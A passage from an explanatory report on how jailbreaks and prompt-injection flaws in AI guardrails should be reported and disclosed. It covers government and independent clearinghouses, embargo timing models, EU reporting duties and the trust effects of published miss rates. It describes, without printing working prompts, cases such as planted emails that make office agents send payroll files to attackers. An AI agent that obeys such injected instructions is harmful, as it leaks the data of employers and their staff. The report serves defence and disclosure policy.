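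After the US directive that took Fable 5 offline, CNAS proposed a government process for handling jailbreak reports. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive the reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and variations of them, and test them on models from across the industry. They would then rate the severity, share the information within the government and authorise publication. They would also meet model providers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

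The proposals differ most in who controls publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a temporary embargo, like those in software security, which usually end after a few months. CNAS would have officials authorise disclosure in a way that minimises security risk, but it sets no time limit, so a researcher could be kept from publishing indefinitely, as under a permanent confidentiality agreement. Because the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, some researchers and foreign developers would suspect it of keeping flaws secret for its own use.

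On the other hand, government agencies can call on experts in weapons and cyberattacks whom a new non-profit would struggle to hire. The independent clearinghouse would also have its own conflict of interest, because the companies it grades would fund its bounties. It would be reasonable to let the independent body set the embargo and let agencies request an extension, with reasons and an end date. Either organisation would need to protect its collection of working jailbreaks.

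### Choosing the date and the detail

Whoever coordinates the report has four main options for publication.

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | The vendor can produce a fix but may delay | The date arrives before the fix |
| Publication after a fix | The vendor works quickly and keeps the researcher informed | The vendor never finishes |
| Early publication | Attackers already use the flaw and users can protect themselves | More attackers learn about it |
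| Partial publication | No complete fix exists | The notice reveals the attack, or is too vague to help |

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is probably the best-known user of fixed deadlines. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, a vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

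In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of early announcements. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the affected product and says when the deadline expires. The announcement contains no technical details, but companies that build on the product can ask its maker about a fix. A coordinator could do the same for a guardrail and, when the deadline expires, publish a warning rather than the bypass itself.

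Evidence of attacks is a good reason to publish some information early, though not necessarily all of it. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws. Syed and Khan note that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reported attempts to exploit them before the public disclosure, but wasn't sure that any had succeeded on real systems. In such a case, Syed and Khan would let someone on call approve a short defensive notice while testing for the full advisory continues. They have tried their framework only on constructed cases.

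Notices can add detail in stages, first disclosing that a flaw exists, then what an attacker could achieve and how to limit the damage, then the general technique, and finally a working prompt or program. CNAS distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt, because anyone can paste in a prompt, while a technique usually takes some skill to apply. A partial notice about the planted email might read as follows.

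> Emails from outside your company can make three office agents send files to a stranger. The vendors have reduced the risk but have no complete fix. Until they have one, we recommend requiring a person's approval before the agent sends any file and leaving the agent without access to confidential folders. We will update this notice on 1 March, or sooner if we learn of attacks.

A real notice would also name the three products and the affected versions, but would still omit the wording of the email.

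### When publication reduces harm

Publication helps users install a fix, but it also helps attackers find users who haven't. To compare the two effects with an invented example, suppose 10,000 companies have installed a vulnerable tool and the maintainer has a fix. If the maintainer releases the fix quietly, then each week 2% of unpatched companies install it and attackers break into 0.01% of unpatched companies. If the maintainer publishes a detailed advisory, these rates rise to 20% and 0.1%.

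Let N be the number of installations. Of those still unpatched, let p be the share that get patched each week and a the share that attackers compromise. An installation stays exposed for about 1/p weeks on average, so attackers compromise roughly N × a/p installations in total, as long as a is much smaller than p.

- Quiet release: 10,000 × 0.0001/0.02 = 50
- Detailed advisory: 10,000 × 0.001/0.2 = 50

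The advisory makes patching ten times faster and attacks ten times more frequent, so the total number of successful attacks stays the same. Publication reduces that total only if it speeds up patching by a larger factor than it increases the frequency of attacks. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Situation | Patched each week | Compromised each week | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
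| Quiet release | 2% | 0.01% | 50 |
| Detailed advisory | 20% | 0.1% | 50 |
| Detailed advisory that few administrators see | 5% | 0.1% | 200 |
| Advisory without attack details | 15% | 0.03% | 20 |
| Quiet release when attackers already know the flaw | 2% | 0.05% | 250 |

An advisory without attack details works best here because administrators rarely need those details to install an update. If attackers already know the flaw, secrecy protects much less, and even the detailed advisory would prevent about 200 of the 250 compromises. Publishing an advisory that few administrators see is worse than publishing nothing, which is a serious concern for agent tools because the person responsible may not know the tool is installed.

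The timing of the harm also differs. In the first four weeks, the detailed advisory would lead to about 30 compromises and the quiet release to about four. Both would eventually lead to about 50, but the quiet release would spread them over more than a year. A vendor that measured the results after a month would wrongly conclude that publishing the details had done far more harm.

### Why a hosted guardrail is different

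A hosted guardrail runs on the vendor's own servers, so a fix protects every user at once, without anyone having to install a patch. Until then, every user is exposed, and the harm depends on how often people use the bypass and how long the vendor takes to block it.

Suppose people use a little-known jailbreak to get five harmful answers a week, and the vendor needs eight weeks to block it, for a total of 40 harmful answers. If the researcher publishes the jailbreak on the first day and its use rises to 50 times a week, the vendor would have to block it in less than six days to keep the total below 40. Unless the vendor responds very quickly, publishing a working jailbreak early does more harm than good.

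Once the vendor has blocked the jailbreak, publishing it does less harm, but it could still expose other vendors. Suppose three vendors have the same weakness and block the jailbreak after one, three and ten weeks. If the researcher publishes it in full after three weeks, people could use it against the slowest vendor for another seven. If publication raises its use from five to 50 times a week, that vendor's model would give 350 harmful answers in those seven weeks instead of 35. The full details should normally wait for the slowest vendor, but a coordinator also needs a deadline for disclosing that the jailbreak exists, or that vendor could delay everything indefinitely.

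The case for early warnings is stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. An employer that uses a hosted email agent can't repair the agent's guardrail, but it can require approvals or disconnect the payroll folder. These precautions serve the same purpose as a patch, and administrators can take them before the vendor has a fix. People who might be attacked with the help of a jailbroken chatbot usually have no setting they can change to protect themselves.

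### What the model omits

The model's most important omission is pressure on the vendor to produce a fix, because it assumes that one already exists. Until there is a fix, the hypothetical tool's users suffer about one compromise a week if nobody publishes the flaw. If a deadline makes the vendor finish in 12 weeks instead of 40, it prevents about 28 compromises. The threat of publication is enough to do this, and nobody has to publish an unfixed flaw if the vendor meets the deadline. But vendors will take the threat seriously only if researchers sometimes carry it out.

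A flaw may also be harder to keep secret than the model implies. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a tool to see what the maintainer changed. Another researcher may find the same flaw, or the first researcher may lose patience and publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers may go public when vendors make legal threats or break their commitments, and they cite one who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

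The model also counts every compromise equally, but a break-in at one payroll provider could expose more people than break-ins at the other 49 companies combined. A coordinator might therefore warn hospitals, banks and large service providers a few days before the public, although each early recipient adds to the risk of a leak. The patching and attack rates are also hard to know in advance, so the model is less useful for predicting the total number of compromises than for deciding what to find out, such as whether attacks have begun and how quickly users updated last time.

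### The EU's 24-hour rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and hardware sold in the EU, requires vendors to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, even during an embargo. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that these reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the Act's full technical rules.

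The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives three deadlines.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Within one month of the full notification |

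For example, a company that learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its file tool must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a fix on 1 October, its final report is due by 15 October.

The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires the final report within 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure" is available. A vendor that can only make a prompt injection less likely to succeed therefore can't postpone the report until it has a complete fix.

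The company files its reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally to ENISA at the same time. The CSIRT then informs its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases, the CSIRT can delay this if sharing the information would create a greater security risk, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Commission specified the conditions for such delays in December 2025. Its guidance of 27 July 2026 did not change any obligations or dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

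A manufacturer can report a flaw to the authorities without publishing it, but Article 14 also requires it to inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. If the manufacturer doesn't do this in time, the national team may inform users instead. An embargo agreement should therefore allow both the official report and a warning to users, without requiring the vendor to reveal how the attack works.

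Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty also covers old and unsupported products, and that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting period. Companies that break the Act risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of global annual turnover, according to CMS's *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*.

### Open-source tools under the Act

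The Act doesn't exempt software just because it is free. The European Union defines a manufacturer as someone who markets a product under their own name, whether paid or free, but it also says that hosting a product on an open repository doesn't by itself count as making it available on the market. A volunteer who publishes a file tool without any commercial activity probably has no reporting duty, while a company that builds the tool into an agent it sells does.

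*Open source software*, a guide by the compliance firm Sorena, explains that donations can make a project commercial if they work like a price, for example if only donors receive updates.

The Act has separate rules for open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that support open-source software without selling it. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says manufacturers must report from 11 September 2026 but stewards will do so "once applicable". The duties that began early are in Article 14, but the stewards' duty comes from Article 24, so it probably starts with the rest of the Act on 11 December 2027.

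Under the Act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component while checking it should also tell whoever maintains the component, fix the flaw in its own product and, where applicable, share the fix. For an open-source library used by hundreds of agents, this could be more valuable than the reports to the authorities, because it helps the maintainer repair the library itself.

### Does the EU rule cover a bypass?

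The reporting duty applies to a bypass only if it involves a covered product and there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. The rules probably apply to the failures discussed so far as follows.

| Event | Must the vendor report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a loose check in a commercial file tool to steal payroll data | Yes | They exploited a flaw in a product on someone else's system |
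| A planted email makes an installed agent send payroll data to attackers | Probably | The attacker had no permission, and the flaw is in how the product uses the model |
| A researcher demonstrates either attack on a test system | No | The Act's introduction excludes flaws found in good-faith testing |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot on the vendor's website | Probably not | The user only accesses a hosted service |
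| A user removes the guardrail from an open-weight model on their own computer | No | The system's owner has agreed to it |

CMS supports the broad reading for agents. It treats a company that builds an AI model into its product as a manufacturer, and gives prompt injection as an example of a vulnerability that arises from integrating a model.

It is less clear whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers hosted guardrails. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the Commission's guidance excludes software that runs remotely and that users only access. But the Act's definition of a product includes its "remote data processing solutions", meaning remote services that form part of the product. A guardrail on a vendor's servers might therefore count if an installed desktop agent depends on it, but the same guardrail behind a website probably wouldn't. Vendors with both kinds of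 product should get legal advice before an attack, because 24 hours is little time to settle the question.

ENISA also plans to accept voluntary reports of vulnerabilities, near misses and other threats, but only after 11 September. Researchers could eventually use this channel to report unexploited flaws in covered products. It would be poorly suited to reporting a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, which may not involve a covered product.

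### The US clearinghouse

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse. Carnegie Mellon University says an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse is part of federal efforts to coordinate "AI vulnerability discovery, validation and remediation", and expects that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC will be able to contribute to it.

That description could refer to flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, flaws in AI systems themselves, or both. A loose check in an agent tool would fit any of these readings. A prompt injection or jailbreak would fit only if the clearinghouse accepts flaws in AI systems, and even then a jailbreak might be excluded if the clearinghouse treats harmful answers as a safety problem rather than a cybersecurity one. Carnegie Mellon's description includes no requirement that vendors report a bypass and no deadline like the EU's. Until the clearinghouse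 publishes clear rules on what it accepts, a researcher with a jailbreak that affects several vendors should report it to each of them directly, and ask CERT/CC for help if any doesn't reply.

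## Whether published limits raise or lower users' trust

A vendor that publishes limitation statements and advisories tells its customers a good deal about how its products fail. Its sales staff may worry that this will lower customers' trust. Sometimes it will, and lower trust is sometimes warranted, because an employer that trusts a weak guardrail too much can lose a lot of money.

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to a guardrail's limitation statement. Researchers have tested other admissions, such as hedged medical answers and adverts that mention a flaw. Some made people less willing to use or trust something, while others had no effect or helped.

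### Trust that matches reliability

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that explain their predictions, separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, such as its reliability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People follow a system's mistakes when they trust it too much and ignore its good advice when they trust it too little.

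Suppose an employer's agent does 1,000 tasks a month and saves $1,500 of staff time. One task in 500 involves hostile content, such as an email with a planted instruction, so the agent processes two hostile items a month. If its guardrail misses 5% of them, an attack succeeds about once every ten months. At $20,000 per successful attack, the expected loss is $2,000 a month, which is more than the agent saves. The expected loss depends heavily on the miss rate.

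| Miss rate | Successful attacks per month | Expected loss per month | Saving minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01 | $200 | $1,300 |
| 2% | 0.04 | $800 | $700 |
| 3.75% | 0.075 | $1,500 | $0 |
| 5% | 0.1 | $2,000 | −$500 |
| 10% | 0.2 | $4,000 | −$2,500 |

An employer who assumed a miss rate of 0.5% would switch the agent on. If the vendor then published the true rate of 5%, the employer would be right to switch it off. A customer survey would record a loss of trust, but the employer would be $500 a month better off. Publication can also raise trust. A cautious employer who assumed a miss rate of 10% would leave the agent off, and a published rate of 2% would be a good reason to start using it.

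The employer may not have to give up the agent. Suppose that requiring a person's approval before the agent sends a file stops nine in ten of the attacks that get past the guardrail, and costs $300 a month in staff time. With a 5% miss rate, this cuts the expected monthly loss from $2,000 to $200, so the agent is worth $1,000 a month after paying for the approvals. With a 0.5% miss rate, the approvals would prevent only $180 of losses a month, which is less than they cost. The employer needs the published miss rate to decide whether to require them.

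Experience is a poor substitute for a published miss rate, because successful attacks are rare. Over six months, the agent would encounter about 12 hostile items. A guardrail that misses 5% of them would stop all 12 about 54% of the time, and one that misses 0.5% would do so about 94% of the time. Six months without a successful attack is only weak evidence that the guardrail is good.

### Whether customers take fright

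A 5% miss rate may alarm customers more than it should, especially if they misread it. It means that 5% of hostile items get through, but a customer could easily take it to mean that attacks succeed in 5% of all tasks. That customer would expect 50 successful attacks and $1 million of losses every month, when the true rate is one successful attack in 10,000 tasks. A vendor can prevent most of this confusion by putting a worked example like the one above beside the figure.

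The experiment closest to this question found no sign that learning about an AI system's weaknesses alarmed people. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK, not chosen for medical knowledge, to rate their trust in 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Beforehand, one group received only basic information about the system, and others also saw examples of its predictions. One of these other groups also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

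The group that learned about this weakness trusted the predictions slightly more than the group with basic information (about 0.73 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). On a longer questionnaire about the system as a whole, the groups did not differ significantly once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants, such as how much they already tended to trust AI.

The study suggests that a specific warning needn't drive people away, but it doesn't show that the warning raised trust. The people who received the warning had also seen one confident prediction and one unconfident one, which the group with basic information had not. Another group saw both kinds of example without the warning, and its trust did not differ significantly from the warned group's.

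Ventura and colleagues expected the warning to bring trust closer to the system's real performance, but their results only partly supported this. People's trust also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases. The set of cases they saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the system's performance, while the information they received beforehand explained only another 3%.

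That comparison probably understates the warning's importance. The system performed better on some sets of cases than on others, so the gap between trust and performance would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. For the trust ratings alone, the two shares were much closer, at about 6% and 5%.

The experiment offers only indirect evidence on this question, because its participants rated an unfamiliar medical system in an artificial scenario, with no attacker and no decision about whether to use the system at work. An administrator responsible for payroll might react more strongly to a warning, or read it more carefully.

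*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that people became more reluctant to use an AI system whose answers expressed uncertainty. In the study, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI help, while the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

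| Result | No hedging | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wanted to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | Not applicable |
| Believed the system was trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | Not applicable |

The first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system but helped them answer more questions correctly. They did not significantly change how able or honest people thought the system was. A vendor that measured only customers' enthusiasm would count these hedges as a failure, even though customers were making fewer mistakes. The impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically insignificant effects on accuracy and agreement.

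The system hedged at random, so the hedging phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because they made people more cautious about a system that was wrong half the time. The same hedging could easily do harm if the system were nearly always right, because people would reject good answers. A vague warning on a strong guardrail has a similar problem, since it encourages caution without showing where caution is needed.

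People also see a hedge as they decide whether to believe an answer. Kim and colleagues studied hedges partly because users might overlook information outside the conversation, where limitation statements usually appear. For agents that work unattended, a limitation statement can help most if the administrator sees it while setting the agent's permissions.

Published figures can also reassure people too much. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which information about a system's accuracy made people rely on it more. An employer who reads that a filter stops 95% of attacks might decide that approvals are unnecessary. In the example, dropping them would raise the expected loss from $200 to $2,000 a month. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that getting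 people to rely on AI appropriately is still difficult, even with accuracy figures and explanations.

### Whether admitting a weakness makes a vendor more credible

Advertising researchers have studied for decades how buyers respond when a seller admits a product's weakness. When a seller only praises a product, buyers can attribute the praise to the seller's wish to make a sale. Admitting a weakness as well makes that explanation less convincing and gives buyers more reason to believe the praise.

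Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano, in *When transparency pays off* (2022), ran three experiments comparing adverts that admitted a weakness with adverts that contained only praise. Among people who were sceptical of advertising, the admission made the advert more credible and increased their intention to buy. Less sceptical people trusted both kinds of advert equally, and the admission didn't reduce their intention to buy.

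This is encouraging for guardrail vendors, because people who buy security software are probably more sceptical than most. But adverts of this kind usually praise the product's most important features and admit weaknesses in minor ones. A vendor does something similar when it admits that its filter doesn't check calendar invitations. Admitting that the filter misses one attack in 20 is different, because people buy it to stop attacks.

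*Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* notes that people tend to have less favourable attitudes towards messages that include negative information, even though they find the source more credible. Publishing a product's limitations might therefore make a vendor seem more honest but still lose it a sale.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found much less encouraging results when they studied people who admit to using AI in their work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which disclosure consistently reduced trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

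Trust fell even when the person said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. A vendor therefore shouldn't assume that careful phrasing will prevent a loss of trust, or that technically minded customers will be untroubled by an admission.

However, admitting to using AI is quite different from admitting a guardrail's limits. A client may think that a designer who used AI took a shortcut. According to the research, published in OBHDP (2025), norms for using AI are still developing, and people may consider some uses inappropriate. Missing some attacks isn't improper for a filter, since all filters do. Schilke's general explanation still applies, though: disclosing something that reflects badly on you can lose you more trust than your honesty earns. The loss is likely to be greatest for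 vendors with the weakest guardrails, whose customers most need the information.

The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) examined ways for news organisations to disclose that they had used AI to write articles. Some disclosures didn't reduce trust, but overall there was a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the articles. Customers who ask a vendor for details of its product's limits may likewise trust the product less after they get them.

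Some disclosures are meant to make people less trusting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* combined the results of 61 papers on labels that tell people when a company has paid for an article or post. The labels reduced credibility and made people like the brands less, but also helped them recognise the content as advertising. Few people would conclude from this that companies should hide their sponsorship. A fall in trust is likewise a poor argument for keeping miss rates secret, although the comparison is loose because a miss rate reveals a weakness rather than a motive.

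### Rivals that publish nothing

A vendor that publishes a 5% miss rate can lose customers to a rival that misses 10% but doesn't disclose it. This seems the most realistic commercial objection to publishing limits, because buyers compare products and an undisclosed rate looks better than a bad one. Vendors already lose some goodwill over precautions. To help it study and stop jailbreaks, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days when they used Claude Fable 5, and it acknowledged that this did real harm to its relations with customers.

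In theory, competition should solve this problem. Suppose four filters miss 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of attacks, and buyers assume that any vendor that publishes nothing is average, at 4.5%. The two best vendors gain by publishing their figures. The other two now average 7.5%, so the one at 5% gains by publishing too. Buyers can then work out that the only vendor that hasn't published is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

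Publishing limits raises buyers' trust in a vendor only if they notice when other vendors publish nothing, believe the published figures and can compare them. Comparison is a serious problem for guardrails, because a vendor could publish a 1% miss rate from an easy test and look better than an honest rival that published 5% from a hard one.

Before signing a contract, large customers can help by requiring every bidder to report results from the same test. Public comparisons also help. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has graded leading AI developers' safety practices since 2024. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the institute's summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. A developer can't avoid a poor grade just by saying nothing, though the grades are far too broad for choosing an email filter.

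Outsiders can also check a published figure, which is a good reason to believe it. A single employer's agent encounters too few hostile items for this, but the agents of a vendor's 1,000 such customers would together encounter 24,000 a year and, at a 5% miss rate, miss about 1,200. An auditor with those records could easily distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 6% one if customers had noticed and reported the attacks. Because many successful attacks go unnoticed, the auditor would be wise to run planted attacks as well.

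### Attackers, lawyers and blame

Attackers can also read limitation statements and use a list of what the filter doesn't check to decide where to start. As with advisories, publishing limits reduces harm only if enough customers respond.

Suppose such a list doubles the number of hostile items that each agent meets. Expected losses would rise from $2,000 to $4,000 a month for employers who do nothing, but fall to $400 for those who respond by requiring approvals. Average losses would fall if more than about 56% of employers required approvals. A vendor that expects few of its customers to read the list should therefore switch approvals on by default before publishing it.

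Lawyers can also use a published limit against the vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs, but the same is true of internal test reports, which a court may order a company to produce. A vendor that has measured a 5% miss rate therefore has a record of it whether or not it publishes the figure, and publishing at least lets it show that the customer knew about the risk. Not testing would avoid creating a record, but would be hard to defend after a serious loss.

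People who distrust warnings worry that a company could publish one, leave the product as it is, and blame customers for whatever happens next because they had been warned. OX Security made a similar complaint when Anthropic left developers responsible for using MCP's local connection method safely.

Whether this complaint is fair depends largely on who can act on the warning. An employer that learns of a 5% miss rate can take precautions. But the employees whose salaries are in the payroll file probably never see the warning, and they have no say in how the employer sets up the agent.

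The example includes only the employer's losses, so it makes the employer's decision look better than it is. Suppose each successful attack also costs the employees $30,000 in total, through fraud and time spent dealing with it. With a miss rate of 2%, the employer expects to lose $800 a month and still gains $700 from using the agent. But the employer and employees together expect to lose $2,000, more than the agent saves. A perfectly informed employer could therefore make the right choice for itself even when the total losses exceed the benefits. Publishing the limit doesn't fix this, so the vendor still has to improve the guardrail, and the employer should bear some responsibility for its employees' losses.

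### When somebody else reveals the weakness

A weakness may become public even if the vendor keeps quiet about it. Schilke told Ober that trust falls even further when a third party reveals that someone used AI than when the person admits it. The researchers made the same point for the University of Arizona about people who stay silent and are found out later. They also said it was unclear whether the loss of trust from disclosing AI use would fade as AI becomes more common.

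A guardrail's weaknesses are likely to be exposed even if the vendor doesn't publish them. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and many independent researchers are looking for them too. If admitting a weakness lowered users' trust by 10 points and having a researcher expose it lowered trust by 25, staying silent would be the worse choice whenever the chance of exposure was above 40%. These numbers are invented, but a vendor that expects to keep a serious weakness secret for years is probably too optimistic.

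Anthropic says it warned clearly at Fable 5's release that every guardrail has some jailbreaks and that people would probably find universal ones eventually. The US government still restricted the model three days later. Officials had their own reasons for acting, so this case doesn't show how customers would have reacted, but it suggests that a general warning that no guardrail is perfect gives a developer little protection when someone reports a specific failure.

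Share prices give a rough idea of how long bad security news hurts a company. Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?* reported figures from a speaker at the Black Hat Asia security conference. Share prices fell by 4% on average after companies disclosed vulnerabilities, and recovered within a month. Disclosure had no effect on the share prices of 40% of the companies.

These figures are correlations from a conference talk, and other news could have moved the share prices. Investors' reactions are also a poor measure of users' trust, since investors care about future profits and may not mind a weakness that costs customers money. A share price can recover because customers forgave the company, never heard about the flaw or couldn't easily switch to another product. Still, if the figures are roughly right, companies that refuse to publish flaws for fear of their share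 price are probably exaggerating the danger.

### An experiment that would test it directly

Researchers could test limitation statements directly by recruiting 1,200 people who choose or manage software for their employers. In a simulated company with the costs and savings from the earlier example, each participant would choose whether to leave an email agent off, switch it on, or switch it on and require approvals. Their payment would depend on how much money the company made over a simulated year, giving them a reason to choose carefully.

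Half of the participants would get a guardrail that misses 0.5% of hostile items, and half would get one that misses 5%. Within each half, a third would see no statement, a third a vague warning that the guardrail may not catch everything, and a third a specific statement with the miss rate and a worked example. All would know the number of hostile items, the loss from an attack and how well approvals work.

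With the stronger guardrail, it is best to switch the agent on without approvals, which earns $1,300 a month, compared with $1,180 if approvals are required. With the weaker guardrail, it is best to require approvals. A good limitation statement should therefore make people more willing to skip approvals when the guardrail is strong and less willing when it is weak. A vague warning would probably make them more cautious in both cases.

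The researchers would need to analyze trust in each guardrail separately. If a statement raised trust in the strong one and lowered it equally in the weak one, the average trust questionnaire score across all participants would not change, even though trust had moved in the right direction for both guardrails.

Suppose that without a statement, 60% of people skip approvals with the strong guardrail and 50% with the weak one, and that the specific statement changes these figures to 70% and 40%. With 200 people in each of the six groups, the researchers would have a little over an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller effects would require many more participants.

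Afterwards, all participants could learn that an attack had succeeded, some from the vendor and others from a journalist. Each would then decide whether to renew the contract. This would show whether people who had seen a specific statement were more forgiving, and whether it mattered who told them.

People may be more careful in a paid experiment than on a busy working day, so a vendor should also run a trial with real customers. It could show the specific statement to a random half of new administrators while they set up the agent, then compare the permissions the two groups choose. With the customers' consent, it could also send harmless test emails with planted instructions and count how often the agent tries to send a file. The test emails would give a result within weeks, without waiting for real attacks. Customers in the other half should get the statement as soon as the trial ends,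 and the vendor should end the trial early if that half is clearly taking greater risks.
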